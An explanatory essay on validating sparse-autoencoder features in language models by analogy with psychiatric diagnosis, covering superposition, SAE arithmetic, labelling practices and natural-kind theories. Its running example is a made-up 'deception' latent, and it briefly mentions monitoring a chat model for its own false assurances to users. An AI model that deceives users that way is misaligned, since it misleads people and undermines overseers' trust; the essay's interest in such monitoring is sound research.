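# Validating interpretability features by the standards psychiatry uses for diagnoses

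## What sparse autoencoders find, and why psychiatry faced the same question

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how the computations inside a trained neural network produce its behavior. One of its most widely used tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that represents the first network's internal activity as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list. Researchers give these entries short names, such as "Arabic script" or "deception", and often speak of them as parts of the network. Researchers still disagree about whether the entries are parts of the network or products of the tool.

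Psychiatrists have argued over the same kind of question for decades. A psychiatric diagnosis groups symptoms that tend to occur together, and its name suggests one underlying condition, but for most diagnoses there is no separate test for that condition. The standards psychiatrists developed for judging diagnoses, and the trouble they had applying them, are useful for judging claims about the inside of a network.

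### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for the token, called the activation. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) analyzed a small model. The activation they studied had 512 numbers, one per neuron.

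Reading such a list neuron by neuron mostly fails, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in that model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. Researchers therefore look at directions instead. A list of 512 numbers is also a point in a space of 512 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions among the neurons. The best-known evidence for meaningful directions comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for single words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) builds on this idea and describes an activation as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature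 is present.

A space of 512 dimensions holds at most 512 directions at right angles to each other, but a language model presumably has to represent far more than 512 things. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. When one feature is present, a reading along an overlapping direction picks up some of it too. This interference is small in high dimensions, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

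*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Two features share a single number *h*. The first adds 1 to it when present and the second subtracts 1. If the first is Arabic script and the second is a DNA sequence, a positive *h* means Arabic and a negative one means DNA. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel and *h* is 0, just as when neither is present. If each feature appears independently on one input in a hundred, both appear together on one in ten thousand, and a decoder that treats positive and negative values separately recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. If each appears on half of all inputs, the same decoder does no better than guessing the average. A purely linear decoder, which can only multiply *h* by a constant and add another, never recovers more than 50%, however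 rare the features are. So superposition works well when features are sparse, meaning seldom present, and the decoder is nonlinear.

Elhage and colleagues saw this happen when they trained small networks. They gave a network five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions to represent them. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

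That is good evidence that superposition can happen, but weaker evidence about how much of it occurs in a large language model. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons, every neuron responds to both features even though the features do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues also found that neurons can become polysemantic without superposition, because a neuron that covers two things ambiguously may lower the model's prediction error more than a neuron that covers one thing cleanly. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, leave open whether the superposition hypothesis is true or only useful. SAEs depend on it either way, because the method assumes that there is a long list of sparse directions to find.

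### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes one activation at a time, which may be written *x*, and treats it in two steps. The encoder turns *x* into a code *z*, a list much longer than *x* in which nearly every entry is zero:

z = ReLU( W(x − b) + c )

*W* is a table of learned weights, *b* and *c* are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of *z* belongs to one latent, and a latent is active when its entry is above zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the code:

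x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each *d* is the direction of one latent, and the *m* directions together are the dictionary. They all have length 1, so that the SAE cannot make its code look small by using very long directions. Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions over a great many activations so as to lower the loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by the constant λ. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations and tried dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) developed the method at about the same time in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

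A toy case shows what each part does. Let the activation have two numbers and the dictionary three latents, whose directions stand at 120 degrees to each other, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel:

d₁ = (1, 0)  d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)  d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Shi and colleagues work through this geometry, but the numbers here are made up for illustration. The offsets are zero, the encoder uses the three directions as its weights, and λ is 0.1. If only the second feature is present, with strength 2, then *x* = (−1, 1.73). The encoder takes the dot product of *x* with each direction and gets −1, 2 and −1. ReLU sets the negatives to zero, which leaves the code (0, 2, 0). The decoder returns 2 × d₂, which is exactly *x*. The error is 0 and the penalty is 0.2, so in this example the autoencoder recovers the feature exactly, even though three features share two dimensions.

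Now suppose the first feature is present with strength 2 and the second with strength 1. Their sum is *x* = (1.5, 0.87). The encoder computes 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the code is (1.5, 0, 0). The second feature is missing from the code, and the first has strength 1.5 instead of 2. The rebuilt activation is (1.5, 0), the error is 0.75 and the loss is 0.90. The code (2, 1, 0) would have rebuilt *x* perfectly with a loss of 0.30, but the encoder only computes one weighted sum per latent and sets negative results to zero, without searching for the best code. Bricken and colleagues chose such a simple encoder partly because a more powerful one might recover information from the activation that the model itself cannot read. If all three features are present in equal strength, their directions cancel, *x* is (0, 0), and no method could distinguish that input from one with no features.

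The penalty also pushes the code slightly below the true strength. In the first case, lowering the code from 2 to 1.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but takes 0.005 off the penalty. Later designs avoid this shrinkage. TopK, for example, drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of the largest entries. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies of SAEs on language, describes a family of such rules.

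For validation, the most important fact about the loss is that it has only two terms, one for rebuilding activations and one for using few latents. It doesn't measure whether a latent means anything to a person or whether the model's later layers use its direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat whether an autoencoder recovers real structure as a separate question from whether its loss is low. But Bricken and colleagues saw early that, because training doesn't use a latent's effects on the model's output, those effects can serve as independent evidence about the latent.

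### Where the label comes from

Training determines a latent's direction and when it becomes active, but doesn't give it a name. To name it, a researcher runs a large body of text through the model, collects the passages on which the latent reaches its highest values, and looks for what they have in common. Because there are tens of thousands of latents to name, another language model usually does this last step. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, the labelling model receives ten documents on which the latent is active, with the active tokens marked, and ten on which it is inactive. It is also instructed to look at the words before the marked tokens. On Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, one latent from the small model GPT-2 has labels from two different language models: "phrases related to mental disorders" and "terms related to various mental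 disorders".

The latent in this example and all its numbers are invented. It belongs to a chat model's dictionary. Among the ten passages that activate it most strongly, one has a husband hiding a debt from his wife, another has a spy giving a false name at a border, and a third has a salesman swearing that the car has never been in a crash. The other seven are similar, and the labelling model labels the latent "deception".

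The ten passages do not confirm the label, because the labelling model wrote it to fit them. Every passage contains a lie, but they also all fit "a character with a secret", "dialogue from crime fiction" and "a statement the reader knows to be false". Choosing among these labels requires passages that distinguish between them, such as a crime novel's description of a harbour, or a falsified expense report in which nobody speaks. The ten include neither, and nobody searched for such passages.

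The strongest passages are also a poor sample of what the latent does. If it is active on 20,000 tokens in the text searched, ten passages show one active token in 2,000, all from the top of the range. Bricken and colleagues measured how much this can matter, using a latent they identified with Arabic script. Script is easy to check by computer, so they could examine the whole range. Arabic script made up 98% of the tokens where the latent's value was above 5, but only 25% of those where it was barely active. Its share of all the active tokens was 81%, still far above its 0.13% share of the text. They argue, reasonably, that high values matter most because they affect the model's predictions most. Even so, someone who looked only at the strongest passages would have overestimated how specific the latent was to Arabic script. The same check isn't available for "deception", which can't be identified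 from a list of characters.

Sharkey and colleagues give further reasons for caution. In 2021 work on the language model BERT, people gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which body of text their examples came from. An older result from image networks raises even more doubt, because arbitrarily chosen directions also produced top examples with a plausible common theme. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that a label is a hypothesis, and add that researchers in the field have too often reported hypotheses as findings.

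A more careful practice is to test a label on text that wasn't used to write it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives two language models up to ten of a latent's strongest examples and five more from each quarter of its active range. Each model writes descriptions and tests the other's. The tests use different articles and include passages on which the latent does not activate. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a label as weak evidence if it rests only on selected activating examples, as the "deception" label does so far.

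### Three things called "feature"

Part of the confusion comes from the word "feature". *'Feature' is overloaded terminology*, a short note by DeepMind's interpretability team, distinguishes three uses. A feature may be a property of the input, such as being in English, a pattern of activity by which a network represents that property, or an entry in the dictionary that an SAE has learned. The note proposes calling the dictionary entry a latent and keeping "feature" for the other two. For validation, it is safer to use "feature" only for the pattern of activity inside the model, because the existence of that pattern is in question.

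In the running example, the property is that someone in the text deceives someone else. The feature, if there is one, is whatever in the model's activations carries that information to later layers. The latent is a direction and an activation rule stored in the SAE. Each can exist without the others. A model may represent deception in a way that the SAE misses. Researchers found a similar gap in 2024, when SAEs trained on ordinary web text generally lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had them. A latent may also be active mostly on passages about lying but correspond to nothing that the model uses.

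*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses a related distinction from philosophy of mind, between a representation's vehicle (the internal state) and its content (what the state is about). A finding about one does not settle the other, so a researcher may identify a real vehicle but be wrong about its content. For example, the direction labeled "deception" might consistently affect the model's computation but represent secrecy or courtroom scenes.

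Researchers also have no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then "cat plus car" counts as much as "cat". If only properties that people understand count, the definition excludes any properties a model uses that people don't understand. They tentatively settled on properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, and admitted that this was slightly circular. Sharkey and colleagues still list the nature of features as an open problem.

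### What a psychiatric diagnosis is

The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) is the handbook that clinicians in the United States and much of the world use to diagnose mental disorders. The American Psychiatric Association published the current version, DSM-5-TR, in 2022. According to the association's *About DSM-5-TR*, the manual contains an official list of disorders, criteria for each, and a descriptive text. The criteria specify which symptoms a person must have, for how long, and what a clinician must first rule out.

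Major depressive disorder is a typical entry. The criteria list nine symptoms, among them low mood, loss of interest, disturbed sleep, fatigue and trouble concentrating. A person needs at least five of them during the same two weeks, and one of the five must be low mood or loss of interest. Two people with five symptoms each can have as few as one in common. The association's *Use of the Manual* (2022) warns that ticking off symptoms is not sufficient for a diagnosis, but clinicians' judgment still rests largely on what patients report and how they behave. The essay *Psychiatric Diagnosis and the Endgame of Validity* contrasts psychiatry with most of medicine, which has physiology as a stable anchor. A doctor who suspects diabetes can measure blood sugar, but there is no such measurement for depression.

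The association wants to change this. In January 2026 it published a roadmap that proposes a process for working biological findings into the manual and eventually aims for biologically grounded categories (*APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM*, 2026). But according to the announcement, the biological patterns now emerging cut across the existing diagnoses.

Even without a laboratory test, one can check whether clinicians agree on a diagnosis. This is reliability, which the association defines as the likelihood that two doctors who assess a patient with the DSM will reach the same diagnosis. Validity is whether the category captures something real about the people in it. A diagnosis can easily be reliable without being valid. If a disorder were defined as low mood in people born on a Tuesday, clinicians would agree on who met the birthday criterion, but nobody would think it marked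 a separate illness. Reliability still matters, because if clinicians cannot agree on who has a disorder, a study of patients diagnosed with it covers a mixed group, and its results are hard to interpret.

Historically, the DSM did better on reliability than on validity. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2026) credits DSM-III (1980) with giving clinicians clearer criteria and a common language, but faults it for making too little progress on whether its labels correspond to anything in nature. *Initial Strategy for the Future of DSM* (2026) reports the same complaint from experts interviewed by the roadmap committee.

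*Psychiatric Diagnosis and the Endgame of Validity* distinguishes several meanings of "valid". A valid diagnosis may correspond to a distinct disease, pick out a real and distinct syndrome, or merely group symptoms that are not an arbitrary collection and help to predict something. Psychiatrists also slide from "validated", meaning supported by evidence, to "valid", meaning true. Since Eli Robins and Samuel Guze set out their criteria in 1970, psychiatrists have gathered evidence from outside the symptom list, such as family history and the later course of the illness. According to the essay, DSM categories do well enough by the weakest meaning, because they carry some predictive information, but fail by the strongest, because they do not line up with separate disease mechanisms.

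### The problem the two fields share

In *Mental Disorders as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, Fried (2026) compares DSM categories to the category of fish. People group fish together because they look alike and live in water, but some, such as lungfish, are more closely related to cows than to many other fish. Although the resemblance is real, fish don't form their own branch of the tree of life. Fried thinks that most DSM categories rest on this kind of resemblance. In *Psychiatry's New Validity Crisis*, Zautra (2025) quotes Jerome Wakefield's similar judgement that most of the categories are syndromes covering many different causes and fail to "carve nature at the joints". Sharkey and colleagues use the same metaphor, from Plato, when they ask how to carve a neural network at its joints.

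Psychiatric diagnoses and SAE features are produced in similar ways. Clinicians noticed symptoms that occur together across patients, wrote a rule for which patients qualify, and named the group. An SAE fits directions to patterns of neuron activity that recur across tokens and learns a rule for when each latent is active. A labelling model then names the latent. In both cases the name encourages reification, the habit of treating a summary as a thing that causes effects. "She sleeps badly because she has depression" is partly circular, because bad sleep is one of the signs that led to her diagnosis. "The model wrote a false statement because its deception feature was active" has the same fault if the latent got its label only because it is active on passages full of false statements.

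Agreement doesn't establish validity in either field. The two GPT-2 labels on Neuronpedia match almost word for word, which is evidence that the labelling is reliable but doesn't show what, if anything, the model uses that direction for. A trained SAE also gives the same code for the same activation every time, but that is like one doctor agreeing with herself. A closer counterpart to the second doctor is a second SAE trained from a different seed, or random starting point.

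The parallel has limits. Interpretability researchers have an advantage in that they can remove a latent's contribution from the activations and rerun the same text as often as they like, while psychiatrists can't do the equivalent with a patient's depression. But psychiatry has the advantage that the DSM's categories came from clinicians who had met the patients, whereas an SAE's come from minimising reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty, neither of which measures meaning.

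A grouping can be real without being the only correct one, so it would also be a mistake to require uniqueness. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition, and Fried doubts that any one classification of mental disorders could serve clinicians, researchers and policymakers alike. Bricken and colleagues asked in 2023 whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", and left the question open. It is easier to test the narrower question of whether a single latent, such as the "deception" latent, tracks something that was already in the model before anyone trained a dictionary on it.

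## Stating what it would mean for a feature to be real

Whether the "deception" latent tracks something real in the model depends on the standard for being real. Requiring a property that every case shares would be too strict, because biological species would fail, and accepting any grouping that people find useful would rule nothing out. Philosophers use the term natural kind for a category that reflects how the world is organized and not only how people choose to sort it. The most widely used account of natural kinds in the philosophy of psychiatry is Richard Boyd's, which allows exceptions.

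### Clusters that have a cause

In an older tradition, a natural kind is defined by a set of properties that all its members have and nothing else has. Many useful categories have no such definition, and Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, took the philosopher Ian Hacking to be saying that people create those categories rather than find them in nature. Boyd replied that in some loose groupings, the properties keep occurring together because something in the world keeps them together. He called these groupings homeostatic property clusters (HPCs). Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps conditions such as its temperature steady.

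A homeostatic property cluster (HPC) kind consists of a family of properties that often occur together and a reason why they do. The reason may be that some of the properties make others more likely, that an underlying mechanism maintains them, or both. No single property is required for membership. Researchers have to find out by investigation, rather than by definition, which properties and mechanisms belong to the kind and how much each one counts.

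Boyd's main example is biological species. A crocodile without teeth is still a crocodile, as Fried points out, and a wolf isn't one despite its sharp teeth. Crocodiles resemble one another imperfectly in anatomy, physiology and behavior, partly because interbreeding spreads genes through the population. The account also allows for animals that don't clearly belong to any species. Evolutionary theory predicts such animals because new species form through intermediate populations. Boyd argues that a definition precise enough to classify them all would hide the variation on which evolution depends. By the same reasoning, a few borderline cases of deception wouldn't count against a deception feature.

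The cause matters because people use categories to predict things. Boyd traces the argument to John Locke, who thought that a substance's observable qualities depend on its invisible structure. Suppose every sample of some metal so far has dissolved in a certain acid because of its structure. This is a reason to expect the next sample to dissolve only if it probably has a similar structure, and people would have no reason to think it does if they had drawn the category's boundaries arbitrarily. Boyd concludes that a category has to follow the causal structure of the world to the extent that people use it for prediction or explanation. This requirement applies to "gene" but not to "fish fork". Being legally married in New York State is a mixture, because the definition involves both consent, which is psychological, and fairly arbitrary rules about who counts as clergy. An entry in a learned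 dictionary could easily be a mixture too.

### What the rival accounts would ask for

Essentialists hold that the members of a kind share one underlying property that produces their other shared properties. For gold, that property is having 79 protons. Where such a property exists, the explanation is hard to improve on, because it accounts for why the other properties occur together and determines exactly what belongs to the kind. Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, acknowledges the appeal of essentialism but notes that species appear to have no such internal property.

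The encoder sets an exact condition for membership in a latent, which is that the latent's entry in the code is above zero. The model computes the same activations whether or not anyone applies this condition, so a sharp boundary in the dictionary is no evidence of a sharp boundary in the model. The exact condition can make essentialism about latents tempting, but it is a bad reason to accept it.

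Peter Zachar, a psychologist who works on the philosophy of psychiatry, proposed treating diagnoses as practical kinds, which means judging a category by how well it serves people's purposes and setting aside whether it is natural. This view has much in its favor. Insurers, clinicians and researchers all use the DSM, and a category may serve one of these groups well without matching any mechanism. A latent may likewise be good for searching documents. The weakness is that knowing a category has been useful doesn't explain why, and without an explanation it is hard to tell whether the category will stay useful when the text or the task changes.

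Slater keeps Boyd's clusters and drops the mechanism. On his account, a kind is good for prediction if its properties are stable in a way he calls cliquish. If five friends form a clique, seeing three of them at the mall is a good reason to expect the other two nearby, however long they stay. Put roughly in terms of probability, a cluster of properties P, Q, R, S and T is cliquishly stable if, for many of its subsets, such as P, Q and R,

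Pr(the cluster as a whole | P, Q, R) is high

and would remain high if circumstances were different in ways that matter to the science concerned. "The cluster as a whole" means a good many of the five properties, not necessarily all. *Informationally-Connected Property Clusters, and Polymorphism* develops the idea of co-occurrence in terms of information theory, and applies it to species whose members come in several distinct forms.

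Slater argues that a mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient for this stability. All up quarks have the same charge and spin, perhaps because of a basic law rather than a mechanism. A working thermostat is a homeostatic mechanism, but it won't keep a room at a steady temperature if the house has faulty wiring. I think the thermostat example is less damaging to Boyd, since one can check for stability as well as for a mechanism.

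Stability alone also gives no reason to expect that a new property found in one member of a kind will appear in the others. In 2013 the zoologists Malcolm Burrows and Gregory Sutton described tiny gears on the hind legs of young planthoppers, which synchronize the legs when the insect jumps. Anyone who saw the gears in one young planthopper would expect to find them in others, because such an intricate structure must have a cause that the others share. The stability of the planthoppers' already known properties would not justify that expectation.

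The philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi requires a kind to have a causal role but not an underlying mechanism. He defines a kind as a highly connected node in a causal network, meaning a property or small group of properties from which many others follow. Gold's atomic number has no working parts, but it helps determine the size of the atom and, when enough atoms come together under the right conditions, the color and melting point of the metal. Khalidi's account includes these conditions, which is helpful for latents because a direction might affect a model's output in a conversation but not in a list of names.

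### How the theory entered psychiatry

In 2011, Zachar, the psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler and the philosopher Carl Craver adapted Boyd's theory to mental disorders. *Natural kinds, psychiatric classification, and the history of the DSM* (Tsou, 2016) describes their proposal that natural kinds in psychiatry are mechanistic property clusters. Networks of biological mechanisms at several levels, from molecules to brain development, interact to produce a disorder's typical signs. If patients with the same diagnosis share such a network, doctors have grounds for predicting how the illness will develop and which treatments will help.

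Tsou argues that schizophrenia, depression and bipolar disorder are kinds of this sort. For schizophrenia, he relies on evidence from drugs. Antipsychotics reduce the activity of dopamine, a chemical messenger, in one pathway of the brain, and they relieve delusions and hallucinations. Large doses of stimulants increase dopamine activity in the same pathway and can bring on delusions and hallucinations, which antipsychotics then treat. Interventions that work in both directions are much better evidence than a correlation. But delusions and hallucinations are only some of the signs of schizophrenia, and Tsou admits that his account is oversimplified. A mechanism for part of a cluster doesn't explain why that part occurs with the rest. Similarly, an experiment in which steering along the "deception" direction made a model lie wouldn't explain why lying occurs with the rest of its cluster.

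In *On Boyd* (1991), Hacking warmly welcomed the theory of clusters but resisted treating kinds of people as natural kinds. People react to the way others classify them, in what he called looping effects, so a category may have to change as its members change. Tsou replies that this only happens if the label changes many people in the same way, as Hacking thought it had with multiple personality disorder. This is less of a problem for interpretability researchers, because naming a latent doesn't change the model's weights, although developers could change them later by using the latent in further training.

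Fried draws a more modest conclusion from the same theory. Mental health problems cluster partly because some lead to others, as sleepless nights lead to poor concentration, and partly because common causes such as trauma lead to many at once. The resulting groups are fuzzy, and Fried thinks researchers have to create diagnostic categories rather than discover them, with more than one accurate way to do it. He also notes that people diagnosed with depression often lose interest in sex, but that antidepressants may be responsible. In that case, part of the apparent cluster comes from treatment after the diagnosis.

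De Canson (2026), in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, asks for more than Fried does. Two patients have the same disease if the same mechanism underlies their illness. In multiple sclerosis, immune cells damage myelin, the sheath that insulates nerve fibers. The damage explains why patients may lose vision, why lesions appear on brain scans, why drugs that suppress the immune system often help, and why disability tends to increase. "Fever of unknown origin", by contrast, groups patients who share only a symptom, so de Canson doesn't count it as a disease. The argument shows only that diseases are homeostatic property clusters if they are natural kinds at all. It also leaves open whether depression, as psychiatrists now define it, is one of them.

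Using Boyd's theory of homeostatic property clusters (HPCs), one philosopher calls depression a natural kind, a psychologist says that people superimpose such diagnoses, and another philosopher leaves the matter open. Much of their disagreement is about what holds the symptoms together, which is an empirical question. Calling a feature an HPC would settle just as little until someone identified what holds its properties together.

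### Where a mechanism begins and ends

In 2009, two years before his paper with Kendler and Zachar, Craver raised a difficulty for Boyd's view of kinds. If kinds follow mechanisms, one has to know where a mechanism begins and ends and when two mechanisms are of the same kind, and Craver argued that human interests help decide both. For example, one could say that the mechanism of multiple sclerosis begins when immune cells attach to myelin, or that it begins with whatever triggered those cells. The body repairs some of the myelin in the relapsing-remitting form of the disease but never does in the primary-progressive form. Whether the two forms share a mechanism depends on how detailed the description is.

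Mechanisms don't always match clusters one to one, either. Different causes can lead to the same symptoms, and one cause can lead to different symptoms in different circumstances. Defining kinds by their mechanisms also risks a regress, because sorting mechanisms into kinds requires an account of kinds, which is what the theory was meant to provide. Khalidi's networks have the same problem, since whoever draws the network decides which properties to merge into one node.

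De Canson accepts that interests affect the level of description but doesn't think this matters. Doctors treat the two forms of multiple sclerosis as one disease or as two, depending on whether the difference affects what they are doing, and a theory of disease should allow for that. But their choice is limited, because no level of description yields a single mechanism that underlies both multiple sclerosis and cardiovascular disease and no other condition. De Canson's reply about boundaries is less complete. It refers to existing theories about what makes a part relevant to a mechanism, without choosing among them.

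The regress is a problem for a general theory of kinds, but less of one for somebody validating a latent, because a researcher working with a single model can point to particular weights. Whether two mechanisms are of the same kind becomes a pressing question only when researchers compare models.

Researchers have to choose a level of detail even within one model. One dictionary might have a single "deception" latent, while a larger one might have separate latents for lies in dialogue, forged documents, and the model's own false assurances to users. The single latent might be enough for a study of fiction, but someone monitoring a chat model for dishonesty needs the model's own false assurances separated from the rest. Both levels could correspond to something in the model, but taking an interest in "deception or DNA" would not make it a feature. A claim about a feature should therefore state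 its purpose and level of detail, so that others can tell which disagreements are about the model.

### What clusters around a latent

The members of a species are animals, and the members of a diagnosis are patients. For a feature, the natural choice is occasions, meaning individual tokens, in context, where the feature is supposed to be present. Four properties of an occasion could belong to the cluster.

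The most obvious is the input. At that point in the text, somebody is deceiving somebody.

Another is that later parts of the model respond. A neuron in a later layer multiplies the activation by its own list of weights, *w*, and adds up the results. If the latent has strength *z* and direction *d*, its contribution to that sum is

z × (w · d)

leaving aside any rescaling between layers. With made-up values of 3 for *z* and 0.5 for *w · d*, the contribution is 1.5. If *w* is at right angles to *d*, it is 0, and the neuron is insensitive to the latent however active it is. Interpretability researchers say that weights "read" a direction when this product is well away from zero.

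The third property is the set of output tokens that the direction directly makes more likely. We can find them with the same arithmetic, using the weights that score each possible next token. For "deception", these might include "lied" and "pretended".

Finally, a researcher can ablate the feature by subtracting *z* times *d* from the activation and then letting the model continue. In the story about the hidden debt, the model might stop writing that the husband changes the subject when his wife asks about money.

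These four pieces of evidence are not independent. Ablation works through the later weights, so removing a direction that they read strongly will usually have some effect. The match between input and output needs explaining. It would be informative to find that a direction active on tokens in passages about deceit also pushes the model toward words about deceit at those tokens, because nothing in the SAE's loss requires that match.

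Some latents may have no cluster. De Canson discusses people with slightly low iron but no symptoms. Their deficiency shows up on a blood test but has no harmful effects, so de Canson doesn't count it as a disease. Iron deficiency anemia does count, because the lack of iron reduces hemoglobin and deprives the tissues of oxygen. The "deception" latent could resemble the harmless deficiency. Its direction might carry information about deceit that a person can detect with an SAE, even though no later weights respond to that direction.

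### What holds the cluster together

One candidate is co-occurrence in the training data. Texts about lies often also discuss secrets, suspicion and confession, and they did so before anyone trained a model on them. De Canson distinguishes the historical cause of a disease from its underlying cause. Smoking may lead to lung cancer in one person and coronary heart disease in another, but an illness is lung cancer, at every stage, because cells in the lung are dividing uncontrollably. Training data, like smoking, are a historical cause. They may explain why a feature formed, but they don't keep it working after training ends.

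The SAE's own training text can also affect what the latent responds to. If the lies in that text occur mostly in crime fiction, the latent may respond to crime fiction in general, even if the model represents lying and crime fiction separately.

The model's weights correspond to the dividing cells. Earlier layers would add the direction to the activation when the text involves deceit, and later layers would respond to it. They would do this even if nobody had trained an SAE.

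The remaining candidate is the dictionary's own loss. Suppose a model has one direction for deception and another for secrecy, at right angles, and its later layers use them separately. On some tokens both features are present with strength 1 (the numbers are again made up), so *x* = (1, 1). If the dictionary has one latent for each, the code is (1, 1), and with λ at 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × 2 = 0.20. A combined latent with direction (0.71, 0.71) can reconstruct the same activation alone, with a strength of 1.41 and a penalty of 0.14. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the combined latent gives a lower loss on these tokens. If deception and secrecy occur together often enough and the dictionary has room, training can produce a latent for "deceptive secrecy" that corresponds to nothing the model uses as a unit. The loss can also affect a latent's boundaries, as in feature absorption, where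 a more specific latent activates in place of a general one on some tokens.

If a mechanism maintains a cluster, the cluster should change when the mechanism does. That suggests a different comparison for each candidate.

| What might hold the cluster together | What to change, keeping the rest fixed | What should happen if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence in text | Use text in which people lie without keeping secrets, and keep secrets without lying | The properties come apart |
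| The model's weights | Disable the later weights that respond to the direction | The latent is still active on the same text, but its effect on the output disappears |
| The dictionary's loss | Train a dictionary with a different loss or size on the same activations | No latent has the same combination of properties |

The comparison in the last row matters most for deciding whether a feature is real. If only the dictionary's loss holds a cluster together, the cluster is an artifact. This follows from Boyd's argument about prediction. The model's past behavior when a latent was active is a reason to expect the same behavior next time only if something in the model connects those occasions, and nothing does when the cluster depends entirely on the loss.

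Slater's account doesn't require a mechanism, but it leads to the same test. A claim about the model has to hold up when the loss changes, because the loss isn't part of the model. If a thousand dictionaries trained with the same loss all contained "deceptive secrecy", the feature would look very stable, but that stability might come from the loss.

The word "only" matters because the loss affects every latent to some degree, and many will be mixtures, as New York marriages are. The weights might group the clear cases of deception together, while the loss determines where the latent stops being active. The feature would then be real, and the latent would be an imprecise guide to it.

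Finding the same feature after one change of loss is also weak evidence that it is real. TopK, for example, still limits how many latents can be active at once. A combined latent takes up one place instead of two, so TopK can produce the same artifact as the old loss for nearly the same reason. The test has to change whatever might have created the cluster, and using a new seed with the old loss doesn't do that.

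### Three strengths of claim

The most modest claim about the "deception" latent is that it is a useful summary. This treats the latent as one of Zachar's practical kinds, so anyone making the claim has to state what the latent is useful for, such as finding passages for a person to review. The claim would fail if a keyword search worked equally well for that purpose. It could be true even if the latent were an artifact of the loss, and defending it doesn't require showing that the model uses the direction.

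A stronger claim is that the latent belongs to a stable cluster of properties. These properties must then occur together in cases that nobody used to write the label, and with dictionaries trained in relevantly different ways. Some of the properties should predict the others. For example, if the latent is active on a new passage involving deceit, ablating it should change what the model writes about the deceit. The claim should include its range, such as conversations in English, because the cluster may be stable only there. The cause can remain unknown, as it does for many groups of symptoms in medicine, provided that the dictionary's training loss isn't the entire cause.

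The strongest claim is that a known mechanism in the model makes a feature's properties occur together. To defend it, a researcher has to identify the weights that add the feature's direction and the weights that respond to it, and show that these weights jointly explain why the properties occur together. The researcher still needs evidence of stability, because a mechanism might work on one prompt and fail on the next.

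Knowing the mechanism lets researchers make predictions about cases unlike any they have examined, as with the planthopper's gears. If the earlier weights turn out to add the direction when a speaker says something that contradicts their beliefs, then the latent should be active on a lie about the weather, even if every known example involves money or crime, and inactive on an honest mistake. Researchers who have found only the weights that respond to the direction can't make that prediction, and for now should claim only that they have found a stable cluster.

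## Choosing the tests: from psychiatric validators to interpretability

Someone who has decided what to claim about the "deception" latent still needs evidence that could count against the claim. Psychiatrists had little such evidence for most of the twentieth century. In other branches of medicine, a pathologist could settle a disputed diagnosis by examining tissue after the patient's death. Psychiatric Times' *Diagnostic Validators and the Question of What Really Exists* recounts how Alois Alzheimer, Emil Kraepelin and others looked for tissue abnormalities behind psychiatric syndromes and found none.

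### Robins and Guze's five phases

Eli Robins and Samuel Guze, psychiatrists at Washington University in St. Louis, wanted a substitute for the autopsy as a way to confirm psychiatric diagnoses. They thought existing classifications rested on principles adopted in advance rather than systematic studies. *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness* (Robins and Guze, 1970) described five phases a diagnosis should pass through.

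Clinical description covers the symptoms, who tends to fall ill, and what tends to set the illness off. Laboratory studies use psychological tests, X-rays or post-mortem examination to look for signs that don't depend on the patient's account. Delimitation from other disorders means writing rules that exclude patients who look similar but probably have something else. In follow-up studies, researchers see the same patients again months or years later. If many now have a different diagnosis, the original group was probably mixed. Family studies check whether the illness is unusually common among patients' close relatives.

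*The DSM validation method and its decision points* (Rodríguez Puente, 2026) emphasizes that the phases feed back into one another. When follow-up reveals a mixed group, psychiatrists revise the description and start again, so a bad result usually changes a diagnosis instead of ending it. A researcher with a bad result for a latent has less freedom, because she can rewrite the label but can't change the direction learned in training.

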